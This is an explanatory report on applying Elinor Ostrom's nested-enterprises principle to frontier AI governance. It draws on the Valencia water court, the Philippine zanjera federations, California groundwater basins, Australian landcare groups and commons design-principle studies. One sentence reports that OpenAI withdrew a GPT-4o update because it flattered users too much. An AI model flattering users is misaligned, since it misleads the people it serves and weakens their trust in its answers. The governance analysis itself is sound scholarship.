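# Nested enterprises and global AI risk: whether a principle from small commons can organize AI governance

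## The nesting principle and the question it raises for AI

"Nested enterprises" is a term from the study of shared natural resources. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, used it for a pattern she found in irrigation systems that had lasted for generations. Farmers on a small canal looked after it themselves. They also belonged to a larger group that ran the canal feeding theirs, and a still larger group ran the works that diverted water from the river. Scholars have since asked whether the same arrangement could work for forests, watersheds and whole regions. It is a much bigger step to ask whether it could help govern advanced artificial intelligence, which poses a risk to everyone.

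The nesting principle is attractive for AI because no world government exists that could order AI companies to be careful, and Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, described people who solved a shared problem without direct regulation by a central authority. The same book also gives reasons to doubt that the principle extends to AI. The largest of her cases involved about 15,000 users, and every case lay within a single country. She also restricted her analysis to users whose actions do not significantly affect the surroundings of people outside the range of the resource, whereas most of the concern about AI is about its effects on people outside the group developing it.

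Ostrom criticized the use of models in which people who share a resource always ruin it unless someone imposes private property or state control. She accepted that these models predict well when a resource is large and its users act independently and never talk to one another, as in the collapse of the Antarctic blue whale fishery. She objected to using them for small fisheries and pastures, where people do talk. "Applying models out of range can produce more harm than good," she wrote. The warning applies equally to anyone who uses her findings about small commons, such as canals, to address global problems without asking what made those findings hold.

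### What Ostrom found

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and one person's use of it leaves less for others. Ostrom separates the resource system, such as a fishing ground or a canal, from the units people take from it, such as tons of fish or cubic metres of water. Many people can use the system at once, but only one can use each unit. Her examples include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, so the definition covers man-made resources as well as natural ones.

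When it is costly to exclude people from a resource, they can free-ride, for example by using a canal but skipping the day when everyone cleans it. When use depletes the resource, people can also take too much. A weather forecast has only the first problem, since reading it leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call such a thing a public good, and Ostrom puts public security in the same class. Safety from an AI catastrophe looks more like public security than like a fishery. Her work is still relevant because, as she points out, conclusions that rest only on the difficulty of exclusion hold for both kinds of good. Its lessons about free-riding should therefore apply to AI better than its lessons about overuse.

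Her long-lived cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Their day-to-day rules differed so much that no particular rule could explain their survival, so Ostrom looked for something more general behind the rules. She arrived at eight "design principles":

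1. Clear boundaries: people know what the resource is and who may use it.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, and that match what users take with what they contribute.
3. A say for most of the people under the rules in changing them.
4. Monitoring by the users, or by monitors who answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions, which depend on how serious an offence is and on its context.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle conflicts.
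7. Freedom from outside governments that challenge the users' right to organize.
8. Nested enterprises, for resources that are parts of larger systems.

Under the eighth principle, groups of this kind organize six activities "in multiple layers of nested enterprises": "appropriation, provision, monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution, and governance". Ostrom uses "appropriation" to mean taking units out of the resource and "provision" to mean building and maintaining it. A head office that only writes rules for local branches would not meet the principle, because monitoring, enforcement, maintenance and conflict resolution also have to happen in several layers.

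Seven of the principles describe all of the long-lived cases. The eighth comes from the larger and more complex ones, the Spanish irrigation systems and a federation of irrigation associations in the Philippines. Ostrom reasoned that farmers on a side canal, the larger group on the canal above, and whoever manages the main diversion works each face different problems. Rules at only one level would leave the system incomplete, and it might not last.

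Marshall (2008), in *Nesting, subsidiarity, and community-based environmental governance beyond the local level*, traces the principle to an analysis of 14 long-enduring cases. Ostrom's own summary table has 14 entries, but she rates only six as robust, three as fragile and five as failures. She finds nesting in four of the six robust cases and marks it "not relevant" in the other two, the Swiss and Japanese mountain commons. Nesting is missing from all five failures. Of the fragile cases, one has it, one lacks it, and in one it is not relevant.

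That pattern is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The oldest cases fit the principles because, as Ostrom says herself, she drew the principles from them. The failures also lacked most of the other principles, and none had more than three of the eight. The table comes about as close as it can to an experiment with a group of groundwater basins near Los Angeles, which it lists both before and after the water users built new institutions. But the basins went from two principles to all eight, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from nesting.

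Ostrom called her list of design principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of them was necessary for success. Marshall notes that she did not intend the eighth, nested enterprises, as a prescription for designing institutions. It is a finding about some irrigation systems and groundwater basins, so anyone who wants to use it for AI has to argue that it carries over.

### Nesting is not a chain of command

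In a nested system, in Ostrom's sense, smaller organizations join something larger but keep their essential autonomy. The layers have to coordinate mostly by cooperating, since none of them can simply command the rest. An army has layers but isn't nested, and neither is a company with a head office, regional offices and shops, because the lower units act on orders and the top can take back any authority it has delegated. Marshall calls such systems monocentric because, however many levels they have, at least the key decisions go through one central command structure.

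This makes nesting one form of polycentric governance, or governance by several decision centres that keep real autonomy from one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren developed the idea in 1961 for the overlapping governments of metropolitan areas. Polycentric governance does not need layers. If ten countries each regulate AI in their own way, the result is polycentric. It becomes nested only if the ten also belong to a larger arrangement that does part of the regulating, and keep powers of their own within it. People who praise polycentric AI governance and people who propose nested AI governance may therefore be recommending quite different things.

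Marshall argues that trust is a reason to keep the smaller units, even if a single large authority would be tidier. A farmer who holds back from taking extra water needs some assurance that the neighbours will hold back too. A higher layer can provide it by watching everyone, but then the farmer has to worry about whether that layer will keep its side of the arrangement, which Marshall calls the problem of vertical assurance. A higher layer helps people to trust their neighbours only as far as they trust the higher layer itself. Marshall expects people to place more trust in units that they created and whose rules they can still change, so absorbing those units would destroy the trust that the larger system depends on.

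The same reasoning suggests how nested systems get started. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson proposed that a large group could overcome free-riding by becoming a federation of small groups, but he did not explain how a group that could not cooperate could reorganize itself. On Marshall's reading, Ostrom filled this gap by observing that a large problem often breaks up into smaller ones, and that people who already trust each other can solve some of these. Larger units later form around the smaller ones. A system designed from the top could also be nested, but its participants would have to build the trust that people in the older systems had before those systems grew.

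### Scale, level and mismatch

Discussions of nesting use the words "scale" and "level" loosely. Marshall takes his usage from Gibson and colleagues (2000) and Cash and colleagues (2006). A scale is a dimension, such as space or time, along which one can measure something. A level is a position on that dimension. The village, the nation and the world are levels on a spatial scale, while a day, an electoral term and a century are levels on a time scale. A layer is one level of governance in a system that has several.

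A scale mismatch, a term from ecology, is a gap between the reach of a problem, in space or time, and the reach of the institution that handles it. Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) drew on examples from southern Africa and the southern United States and hypothesized that such mismatches cause many failures in managing natural resources. Under their stricter definition, a gap counts as a mismatch only if some function of the system breaks down, management becomes inefficient, or an important part of the system disappears.

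The strictness is useful because some gaps are harmless. Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, compared the areas that permits covered with the areas over which ecological conditions varied. The permits typically covered larger areas, and they proposed that effective management should reach more broadly than the variation it deals with. An institution that reaches further than its problem may therefore be fine. The worry with AI is that institutions don't reach far enough. A national regulator's authority stops at the border, but a model that a company trains under that regulator can do harm abroad.

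Mismatches can also involve time. In *Multilevel Governance and Cross-Scale Coordination for Natural Resource Management*, Markelova and Mwangi give the example of officials with short electoral cycles who manage resources that need long-term planning. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it had to guard against harms that might not appear until after current officials had left office. It could also have the opposite problem if it needed years to pass a rule about models that changed within months.

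According to Cumming and colleagues, resolving a mismatch usually takes institutional change at more than one level. This is a reason to take nesting seriously for AI. It also counts against the simplest proposal, which is to add a global body and leave the institutions below it unchanged.

### The layers around frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a national or global scale because people misuse it or lose control of it. Five layers of governance bear on this risk. The lowest is the team inside a developer, such as the one that tests a new model for dangerous abilities. The second is the firm, whose managers decide whether to release the model. The third is industry bodies, where competing firms can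 agree on common practices. The fourth is state, national and European Union regulators. The fifth is international institutions, which have no authority above them to enforce what their members promise.

A diagram of these layers would look much like one of an irrigation federation, but that is weak evidence that the layers are nested. Ostrom never wrote down a test for telling nested layers from stacked ones, but her account and Marshall's together supply one. Layers are nested only if the units have their own authority, each layer handles what the one below cannot, and the layers trust and inform one another.

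A unit has authority of its own if it can make and enforce some decisions that a higher layer may not reverse at will. Formal decentralization is poor evidence of such authority. Markelova and Mwangi report cross-country research by Ribot and colleagues on central governments that announced a transfer of power over natural resources to local bodies. These governments limited the powers they handed over and chose local institutions that answered to the centre. In AI, a safety team lacks authority of its own if it can recommend a delay but managers can overrule it without giving a reason.

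The requirement that each layer handle what the one below cannot is a demand on the higher layers. They have to add something. Marshall's examples are spillovers, which are costs or benefits that one unit's decisions impose on outsiders, and conflicts between groups that the groups cannot settle themselves. An international body that repeated what national regulators already did would fail here, however many countries joined it. So would a set of layers that each handled its own share well and left the worst danger to nobody. (Deciding which task belongs to which layer is a problem in its own right, and the usual guide to it is the principle of subsidiarity.)

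Trust and information have to run in both directions. Lower layers need to trust that the higher one will do its part, and the higher one needs to learn promptly of problems below. Marshall warns that although decentralization helps a system detect local trouble quickly, news of a larger disturbance may arrive late or garbled at the only layer that could respond to it. This is probably the hardest of the three requirements to meet for a risk that could spread across borders.

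Governance can have several layers without being nested in Ostrom's sense. In Port Lameron, a Nova Scotia harbour and one of Ostrom's fragile cases, fishers had worked out rules for their own waters, while the federal government had authority over the whole coast. Federal officials developed one standard set of regulations for the entire coast and froze the number of herring-net licences without prior notice. An organization chart would have shown both layers, but Ostrom's table records nesting there as absent. A chart of AI governance with five rows would likewise not show whether the layers are nested.

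## How nesting worked in irrigation, groundwater and other small commons

The government above the fishers of Port Lameron wrote one set of rules for a whole coast. Farmers around Valencia, Spain, instead elected the officers above them, who judged each dispute by the rules of the canal where it arose.

### The canals and water court of Valencia

The Turia River feeds eight major canals near the city, which water about 16,000 hectares of mostly tiny farms. According to Ostrom, the farmers on seven of these canals form self-governing communities. Rain is scarce and the river's flow varies widely, so in most years the farmers don't have enough water and must divide what there is.

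A farmer decides what to plant. In an ordinary year of low water he also decides how much to take when his turn comes, as long as he wastes none. Turns run in a fixed order from the head of the canal to its tail. If he doesn't open his gate when the water arrives, he waits for the next round.

The canal community is the next layer. Every two or three years the landowners elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. He fines offenders, settles quarrels over water on the spot, and appoints the guards and ditch-riders who patrol the canal. The farmers also elect a committee from the canal's main service areas, which decides when to shut the canal for annual maintenance and how to organize the work.

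The seven syndics form a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, at the level above the canals. It meets on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral, without lawyers and before many onlookers. A presiding officer questions the parties. The syndic of the canal concerned stays out of the decision, and the others rule at once, under that canal's own rules. Afterwards the syndics may hold a second meeting on matters that no canal can settle alone, such as when to start the procedures for seasonal low water.

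Authority moves upward in an emergency. When a severe drought begins, farmers are expected to water only the crops that need it most. If the drought goes on, the syndic increasingly decides how long each farmer may have water. The farmers know this procedure in advance, and anyone who thinks the syndic unfair can bring him before the weekly court.

Ostrom had no figures on cheating in Valencia, but books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive from Castellón, which had a very similar system. Guards there imposed more than one fine a day. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in all. With about 200 recorded thefts, the rate was 0.8%. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times the recorded number would put the rate near 3%. The fines were usually no more than a few pennies, and farmers brought about a third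 of the accusations.

Spanish historians have found Ostrom's picture of these canals somewhat idealized. *El ejercicio de la autonomía local en las acequias de la Huerta* (Peris-Albentosa, 2015) describes government by an elected but oligarchic board, a practice that 18th-century bylaws then made official. Ostrom's own material shows a similar pattern in Alicante, further down the coast, where a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. A nested system can evidently last for centuries without giving everyone in it much say.

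### The federation at Bacarra-Vintar

A zanjera is a society of Philippine farmers who build and run an irrigation system together. Ostrom cites a count of 686 communal irrigation systems in the province of Ilocos Norte in 1979, while Lewis (1991), in *Ilocano Irrigation*, counts more than a thousand zanjeras there. Nine of them share a dam across the Bacarra-Vintar River. The dam is 100 metres long, and the farmers build it from bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, in some years three or four times.

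Rebuilding the dam takes several hundred people about a week. The nine zanjeras had between 20 and 73 members each, so none could do the job alone. The federation exists for this task and does little else.

Within each zanjera, work teams of five to ten members maintain the smaller canals. The zanjera elects a maestro as its head, along with a secretary, a treasurer and a cook. It makes its own rules, manages its own money and fines members who miss work. The nine maestros form the federation's board, which decides when to repair or rebuild the dam. The federation has no financial claim on its members because each zanjera contributes labour and materials instead.

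They also divide the work in a way that makes it easy to check. The five largest zanjeras send one team each, and the four smaller ones combine to form two. They use a flexible rod to mark off seven sections of the dam, roughly in proportion to the size of each team and the difficulty of the riverbed. Every team can then see whether the others are keeping up. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed about two of them.

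Water rules apply only when water is short. The zanjeras then take turns, and in very dry periods those downstream get the whole flow for several nights in a row. After giving notice and getting agreement, the downstream zanjeras send their own teams up the canal to close the side gates, and other members stand guard so that upstream farmers don't take the water.

Robert Siy, whose fieldwork Ostrom relied on, calculated that the federation could grow more crops by sending more water downstream. But it shares water roughly in line with the labour and materials each zanjera contributes. The three zanjeras that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%. Giving the downstream zanjeras more water would have meant asking them for more work, which they might not have been able to provide. When Siy asked members about their main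 irrigation problems, most named the yearly damage to the dam, and none complained that the water was distributed unfairly.

The zanjeras built the federation themselves, and it grew slowly. Two already shared a dam and canal when a third joined them under a written agreement in 1906, and others followed one by one into the 1950s. National law played a part only later, when the Philippine Water Code of 1976 limited water rights to individuals and "juridical persons," so the federation registered as a corporation in 1978.

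Other zanjeras have layers within a single society. The SES Library, an online collection of case studies on shared resources, describes Zanjera Danum, which irrigates about 1,500 hectares in the same province. It has 32 subunits with their own leaders. Above them are an organization for each branch of the canal and one for the entire system.

### Courts and state law in California

The groundwater basins near Los Angeles needed more help from courts and state agencies. Cities and water companies there were pumping water out faster than the basins refilled. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the other main users of one basin, the Raymond Basin. The court asked a state agency to work out how much water the basin could supply. The pumpers used that figure to negotiate their own cuts, and the judge made the agreement binding, even on the one company that refused to sign. A state agency then monitored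 the pumping.

Two other basins, West and Central, are connected underground. West Basin draws much of its water from Central Basin, so pumping in Central affects the supply in West. Neither group of pumpers could fix this alone. In 1955 the state passed a law that allowed residents to create a district that could tax pumping and buy water to replenish the groundwater. Local voters created one covering both basins in 1959.

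Ostrom counts these basins as a success for self-government, and the users wrote the main rules themselves. But a court could compel the holdout and a legislature could create a taxing power, whereas countries have no such court above them.

### Why a federation can work where one large group cannot

Mancur Olson proposed turning a large group into a federation of small ones, which can reduce the number of relationships that members have to watch. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so if 1,000 users each need to be sure of every other user, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to watch.

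The 1,000 members could instead form 40 groups of 25, with each group sending one delegate to a council. Each group has 300 pairs, so the 40 groups have 12,000, and the 40 delegates add another 780. The total of 12,780 is about 1/39 of the number without groups. An ordinary member has 24 people to monitor instead of 999.

More layers reduce the number of pairs further. If 100 groups of ten send delegates to ten groups of ten, and those groups send delegates to one last group of ten, only 4,995 pairs remain. More layers are not always better, though, because the count assumes that a delegate can answer for the people who sent him. In the three-layer version, a member knows nothing firsthand about 990 of the others and has to rely on what delegates report. If delegates cover up for their own groups, the council will believe that all 1,000 people are keeping the rules when many are breaking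 them.

Real irrigators had to watch each other even less than we would expect from the arithmetic. When farmers take turns, the one whose turn is ending would like to keep the water a little longer, but the next farmer is waiting at the gate. These two have the most reason to stop each other from cheating, and both are already there to do it.

Counting pairs doesn't explain why anyone would start. Ostrom's answer, that some subgroups organize early because their members already trust one another, becomes more precise in her later work. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, compares what each user *i* expects to gain under new rules, BN, with what the same user gets under the old ones, BO. The incentive to change is

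D*i* = BN*i* − BO*i*

Against this the user sets three costs: the time and effort of agreeing on the rules (C1), the short-term cost of changing how one uses the resource (C2), and the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep (C3). New rules are possible only if there is some coalition, large enough to adopt them, in which every member *k* expects

D*k* > C1*k* + C2*k* + C3*k*

A few dozen neighbours who have shared a canal for decades can agree quickly and monitor one another easily, so C1 and C3 are low. A thousand strangers might gain just as much from new rules but never adopt them because C1 and C3 are too high.

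Ostrom writes that a higher layer can lower these costs for the groups beneath it by providing accurate information about the resource, places to settle conflicts, and support for local monitoring and sanctions. The Raymond Basin's pumpers got all three from the court and the state. Ostrom also warns that a coalition is more likely to choose rules that benefit itself and harm others when an outside authority enforces them. A coalition that has to enforce its own rules has a reason to make them acceptable to everyone else, because policing resentful people takes more work.

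This is again Marshall's problem of vertical assurance, or trust in the layer above. Ostrom draws on a similar idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied why people pay taxes. Levi argued that although the state can punish people who don't pay, most taxpayers pay willingly if they trust the rulers to keep their bargains and other taxpayers to pay too.

Valencia and the zanjeras both use rules and incentives, rather than relying on goodwill, to keep their officers trustworthy. A Valencian syndic farms on the canal he runs, so he suffers if he runs it badly. He also has to win re-election, and he can't judge cases involving his own canal. Many zanjeras pay their officials partly with the use of plots at the tail end of the system, where water arrives last. If an official lets upstream farmers take too much, his own rice dries out. These arrangements make the higher layer trustworthy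 by tying its officers to the same resource as everyone else, so they would be hard to copy where those who govern don't depend on what they govern.

### How strong the evidence is

Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted, so they can show how nesting works but not how often it succeeds. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) provides a broader test, using 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource, drawn from 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. For each case, it records whether management succeeded and which principles were present. It splits three of the eight principles in two, making eleven to test.

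Of the 77 cases, 51 had enough information to test the nesting principle:

| | Nesting present | Nesting absent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cases | 27 | 4 |
| Failed cases | 13 | 7 |

About 68% of the nested cases succeeded, against 36% of the others. The gap is sizeable, but only 11 cases lacked nesting, so it could be partly luck. Cox and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least this strong if there were no real connection. For nesting, that probability was 0.065, which meets the looser threshold of 0.10 but not the usual one of 0.05. All the other principles met the usual threshold.

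The threshold itself deserves little weight, because moving a single case can change the result. The principle about freedom to organize has the same counts except that one successful case is in the other column, and it passes at 0.032.

Cases that fit the nesting principle outnumber those that don't by 2 to 1, the lowest ratio of the eleven principles. For having monitors who answer to the users, the ratio is 11.7 to 1. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an earlier version based on 112 studies, also found nesting the weakest, with 34 cases in favour and 16 against. The ratio for nesting is low because many communities failed despite having it. Thirteen of the 20 failed cases had nesting, whereas only one of the nine failures with data on accountable monitors had such monitors.

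A third of the cases could not be used to test nesting because the case studies had too little detail about layers or the outcome was unclear. If researchers tend to mention a federation when it seems to have helped, leaving these cases out would make nesting look better than it is. But Cox and colleagues counted links between a user group and a larger government as nesting, as well as links among user groups. If some of those governments simply gave orders, the count would include systems that were not nested in Ostrom's sense, and the true effect could be larger.

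The correlation also doesn't show whether nesting causes success. The zanjeras at Bacarra-Vintar were already working societies when they federated, so success may also lead to nesting. Cox and colleagues mention a clear example of reversed causation in Indian forests, where Agrawal and Chhatre found that villages with guards had worse forests, probably because villagers hired guards once their forests were in trouble. Cox and colleagues also cite Singleton and Taylor, who argued that successful groups are communities of people vulnerable to one another, which is why they can follow the principles at all. If so, nesting could be more a sign of a healthy community than a cause of its success.

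Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, studied how the principles combine in 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry. They found that clear limits on who may take part mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay put. Rules that suited local conditions and benefits in proportion to what people put in mattered for every type of resource. These findings make it risky to apply nesting without the other principles.

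Ostrom reports a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by the government. Lam compared their physical condition, the water they delivered and the crops they produced, controlling for factors such as terrain and size. The farmers' systems did better on all three measures, although many had dams of mud, trees and stones while the government's had modern engineering.

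The difference is easy to see at the tail end of the canals, where farmers suffer first if those upstream take too much. In a comparison of 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones in Nepal, cropping intensity at the tail end was 237% for the farmers' systems and 182% for the government's, where 200% means two full crops a year on all the land. This is good evidence for local self-government, which nesting is supposed to protect, but not for nesting itself, because nobody in these comparisons compared farmers' systems that had several layers with those that had one.

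### Australia's attempt to scale up

Australia tried to build the upper layers on purpose. In 1989 its federal government began funding "landcare" groups, typically of 20 to 30 farmers, who worked together on problems such as soil damage. By 1997 there were about 4,270 of them. But salt and water move across whole river catchments, so governments wanted larger bodies to plan the work and recommend which projects to fund. Marshall examines the results of this effort.

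The Blackwood Basin Group, a regional body in Western Australia, covered 37,000 people and took care to consult them. It divided its region into nine zones, and the people in each zone nominated a committee that helped make the funding recommendations. This was a nested system in Ostrom's sense, and Marshall found it rare. Elsewhere, governments mostly set up regional bodies without asking the landcare groups, assuming that groups in need of money would cooperate. Many groups came to see the new bodies as "just another level of bureaucracy", and cooperation suffered.

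From 2000 the governments moved to fewer, larger regions, 56 for the whole country. They wanted to manage connected environmental problems together, and the federal government also wanted a number of bodies it could keep track of. The Blackwood group became one of six subregions under a new council responsible for 193,000 people. At a workshop Marshall ran in 2005, local participants complained that the region had been "imposed on us".

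The new councils depended on government money and had to account for it in detail. The paperwork took up time, put volunteers off and favoured projects with quick, measurable results over the slow work of building trust. The council above Blackwood struggled to persuade the government to pay for the nested system that Blackwood already had. The regional bodies answered mainly to the governments that funded them, although on paper Australia had added a layer and moved decisions closer to the farmers.

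Marshall advocates nesting, and his account rests on documents, official reviews and what people told him. He gives no measurements of soil or water, so the larger regions may have done some environmental good despite the resentment. His evidence on trust is more convincing, because the complaints came from people who had joined voluntarily and whose cooperation the programme needed. By 2008 the chairs of the regional bodies had begun to meet every year in a national forum, where they pressed governments to stop managing them so closely and to treat them as equal partners.

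## Which conditions of small commons hold for frontier AI

Australia's regional bodies had trouble winning farmers' trust even though they all lay within one country, under a federal government that paid for them. A system for AI risk would have to connect countries that have no government above them. Ostrom considered problems of this size herself. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, asked whether the lessons of canals and fisheries could help to protect the climate and biodiversity. They gave six reasons to expect more difficulty:

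1. Numbers. The more people share a resource, the harder it is to organize them, agree on rules and enforce the rules.
2. Cultural diversity. People from different cultures may struggle to find shared interests, and conflicts between rich and poor countries add to the problem.
3. Interlinked resources. Climate and biodiversity affect each other in more complicated ways than a forest and a pasture do.
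4. Accelerating change. Lessons from the past go out of date before people can apply them.
5. Unanimous consent. A treaty needs voluntary agreement, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins.
6. Only one globe. Villagers who ruined a pasture could once move to another, but humanity has nowhere else to go.

They wrote that these challenges "clearly erode the confidence" with which anyone can build on local successes. They still hoped that global institutions could build on local and regional ones, so Ostrom left open whether nesting would work at the global level.

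The number of participants is less of an obstacle for AI than for the climate, because few organizations can build the most advanced models. The need for unanimous consent is at least as much of an obstacle for AI as for the climate, because no judge can bind a country that wants to attract developers with looser rules the way a judge bound the holdout in the Raymond Basin. AI also has a version of the problem of interlinked resources, since a government may see it as a danger, a source of growth and a military asset at once, which makes it hard to negotiate about the danger alone.

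The pace of change may be an even greater obstacle. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists moderate rates of change as one of five conditions that make a commons easier to govern, though few places meet all five. The others are inexpensive and reliable monitoring, frequent face-to-face contact, low-cost ways to keep outsiders away, and users who support enforcement.

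Monitoring can fail even when government scientists do it. In the 1980s Canadian fishery scientists estimated that northern cod stocks were recovering, and the government set generous catch limits. Fishers close to shore, who were catching smaller and smaller fish, doubted the estimates. The fishery later collapsed. Dietz and colleagues blame several mistakes, including treating separate cod populations as one stock and relying on offshore data. An AI regulator that relied on summary reports could likewise miss a danger that was obvious to a developer's own staff.

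### Stern's six conditions

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, identified six features that Ostrom's local cases tended to share. The commons covered a limited area and had at most a few thousand users. The users took from the resource on purpose, and the same people gained and lost from overusing it. They had a common culture, and they could learn by trial and error because the resource recovered within a human lifetime and behaved much the same from year to year. Global commons such as the climate lack all six features, and Stern found few successes among them to learn from.

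Stern extended the comparison to new technologies, whose dangers he treated as "risk commons". In a risk commons, people share exposure to a danger. As Berge and van Laerhoven explain in *Governing the Commons for two decades* (2011), a technology creates this problem when its use exposes people other than its users to possible harm. Frontier AI fits the description well, since a company earns money from a model while people who never use it bear some of the risk.

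The table's columns on small and global commons follow Stern. He did not assess frontier AI, so the last column is this report's judgment of how far each condition holds for it.

| Condition | Small commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic reach | Local or regional | Global | Fails: a model from one country can do harm in any other |
| Number of actors | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions | Holds for developers: about a dozen lead the field |
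| Awareness of harm | Users exploit the resource on purpose and live off it | Harm is an unintended by-product | Partly holds: nobody intends the harm, but developers discuss it openly |
| Overlap between those who gain and those who lose | Costs stay mostly among the users | Costs fall on other places and generations | Mostly fails: developers share the danger, but most potential victims are outsiders |
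| Shared culture | Similar culture and institutions | Many cultures and political systems | Partly holds: strong among researchers, weak between leading states |
| Ability to learn | Good | Limited | Holds for small failures, fails for a catastrophe |

The conclusion about reach is the easiest to defend, because a developer can sell access to a model over the internet to customers in many countries. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

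Frontier AI has few enough developers to resemble a small commons. Garrido-Merchán notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that only a handful of firms and states have access to the computing clusters needed to train frontier models. About a dozen companies lead the field, most of them in the United States or China. Twelve companies make 66 pairs that would have to watch each other, compared with 190 pairs in the smallest zanjera in the Bacarra-Vintar federation, which had 20 members.

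That number could rise. Ostrom and colleagues describe how annual US sales of jet skis and similar craft tripled within a decade, bringing conflict with people already using the water. In many other places, they add, new users don't share the existing users' understanding of the rules. The existing users may then stop restraining themselves and join a race to use up the resource. AI developers could react the same way if cheap frontier training brought in newcomers. The dozen also includes only the companies that build the models, while the group with access to powerful models, any of whom might misuse them, is far larger.

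AI is easier to govern than the climate in one respect, because its developers have thought about catastrophe, whereas drivers rarely think about the atmosphere when they start their cars. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

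Catastrophic AI risk is a forecast, and nobody can gauge it as reliably as a farmer can see a canal running low. Ostrom and colleagues list reliable indicators of a resource's condition among the things that help users see the benefits of organizing. Knowing about a risk also doesn't guarantee restraint. Stern points to parts of the American coal and oil industries, which helped generate opposition to climate science in order to block limits on emissions.

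With frontier AI, there is little overlap between those who gain from a risk and those who could be harmed by it. Developers would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, which gives them more reason for care than a factory owner whose smoke drifts to another continent. But a company keeps the revenue from a risky release, while almost everyone it puts at risk is an outsider. An AI executive bears only a tiny share of the danger the company creates, unlike a Valencian syndic, who damaged his own farm if he ran his canal badly.

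Culture is harder to judge. Researchers at the American companies read the same papers and sometimes move between companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments have much less in common. This matters partly because culture affects what people believe. Henry and Dietz, as summarized by Berge and van Laerhoven, separate trust that others will act as agreed from trust in the information they provide, and propose that people trust information more when it fits what they already believe. Two governments could therefore each be willing to keep an agreement on dangerous models and still disagree about which models are dangerous.

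Developers can learn from small failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. Developers can also learn from one another's mistakes, whereas there is only one climate to learn from. But there might be no second chance after a catastrophe. For a similar reason, Wiener (2016) treats rare catastrophic risks as a distinct type of problem in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. He argues that societies can overcome an ordinary tragedy of the commons by learning from experience, but tend to misperceive and neglect rare catastrophes.

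### Few developers, worldwide harm

Frontier AI involves as few actors as a village commons, but its effects are global, like those of climate change. A global problem can still be manageable. Dietz and colleagues compare carbon dioxide with the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Both affect the whole planet, but the concentration of ozone-destroying gases appeared to stabilize after countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while efforts to limit greenhouse gases had had no visible effect by 2003.

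Having few developers ought to help too, but Ostrom's comparison of each user's gains and costs under new rules suggests that it isn't enough. A dozen companies could reach agreement at low cost, but the short-term cost of changing behaviour could be very high for a company that has to hold back its best model while a rival releases one. The gains are a bigger problem, because most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to other people and so doesn't enter the company's own calculation. Even if all twelve companies agreed, they could therefore settle on more risk than the rest of the world would accept.

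The small number of frontier AI companies also offers little protection against a single offender. According to Ostrom and colleagues, some users of a commons always free-ride, some cooperate only if they feel sure that free-riders won't exploit them, some are willing to cooperate first, and a few may be real altruists. Cooperation can spread if there aren't too many free-riders at the start. The canals at Castellón survived regular thefts of water because each theft did limited damage, but if one of twelve AI companies causes a catastrophe, the restraint of the others won't undo it.

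Frontier AI therefore differs from small commons mainly in who would suffer the harm and whether anyone could reverse it, and less in how many parties must agree. Adding layers to make negotiation easier, as the zanjeras did, would address a part of the problem that is already fairly small.

### How Stern changed the principles

Stern judged that most of Ostrom's principles still apply to global resources and technological risks. He rejected only the first, which calls for clear boundaries, because a resource that affects the whole planet has no useful boundary. He was unsure whether rules could fit local conditions when the relevant conditions are those of the entire Earth.

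Stern kept nested layers but warned that giving lower layers the freedom to make their own rules is very difficult in a global commons and "can even be counterproductive". A company or country can use that freedom to shift harm onto outsiders. He proposed restricting local autonomy in some matters and allowing it in others, or giving lower layers a reason to act in the wider interest. Large companies, for example, may accept costly environmental practices to protect their reputation with customers and investors.

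Berge and van Laerhoven list the seven principles he arrived at for global commons. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Invest in science to understand the resource, its users and the people whom its use affects.
2. Set up independent monitoring that answers to all the interested and affected parties.
3. Give those parties a meaningful part in choosing the questions, interpreting the science and making the rules.
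4. Combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion.
5. Have higher-level bodies help lower-level ones to take part.
6. Connect many kinds of institution, from local to global, in making rules, monitoring and imposing sanctions.
7. Plan for institutions to adapt and change.

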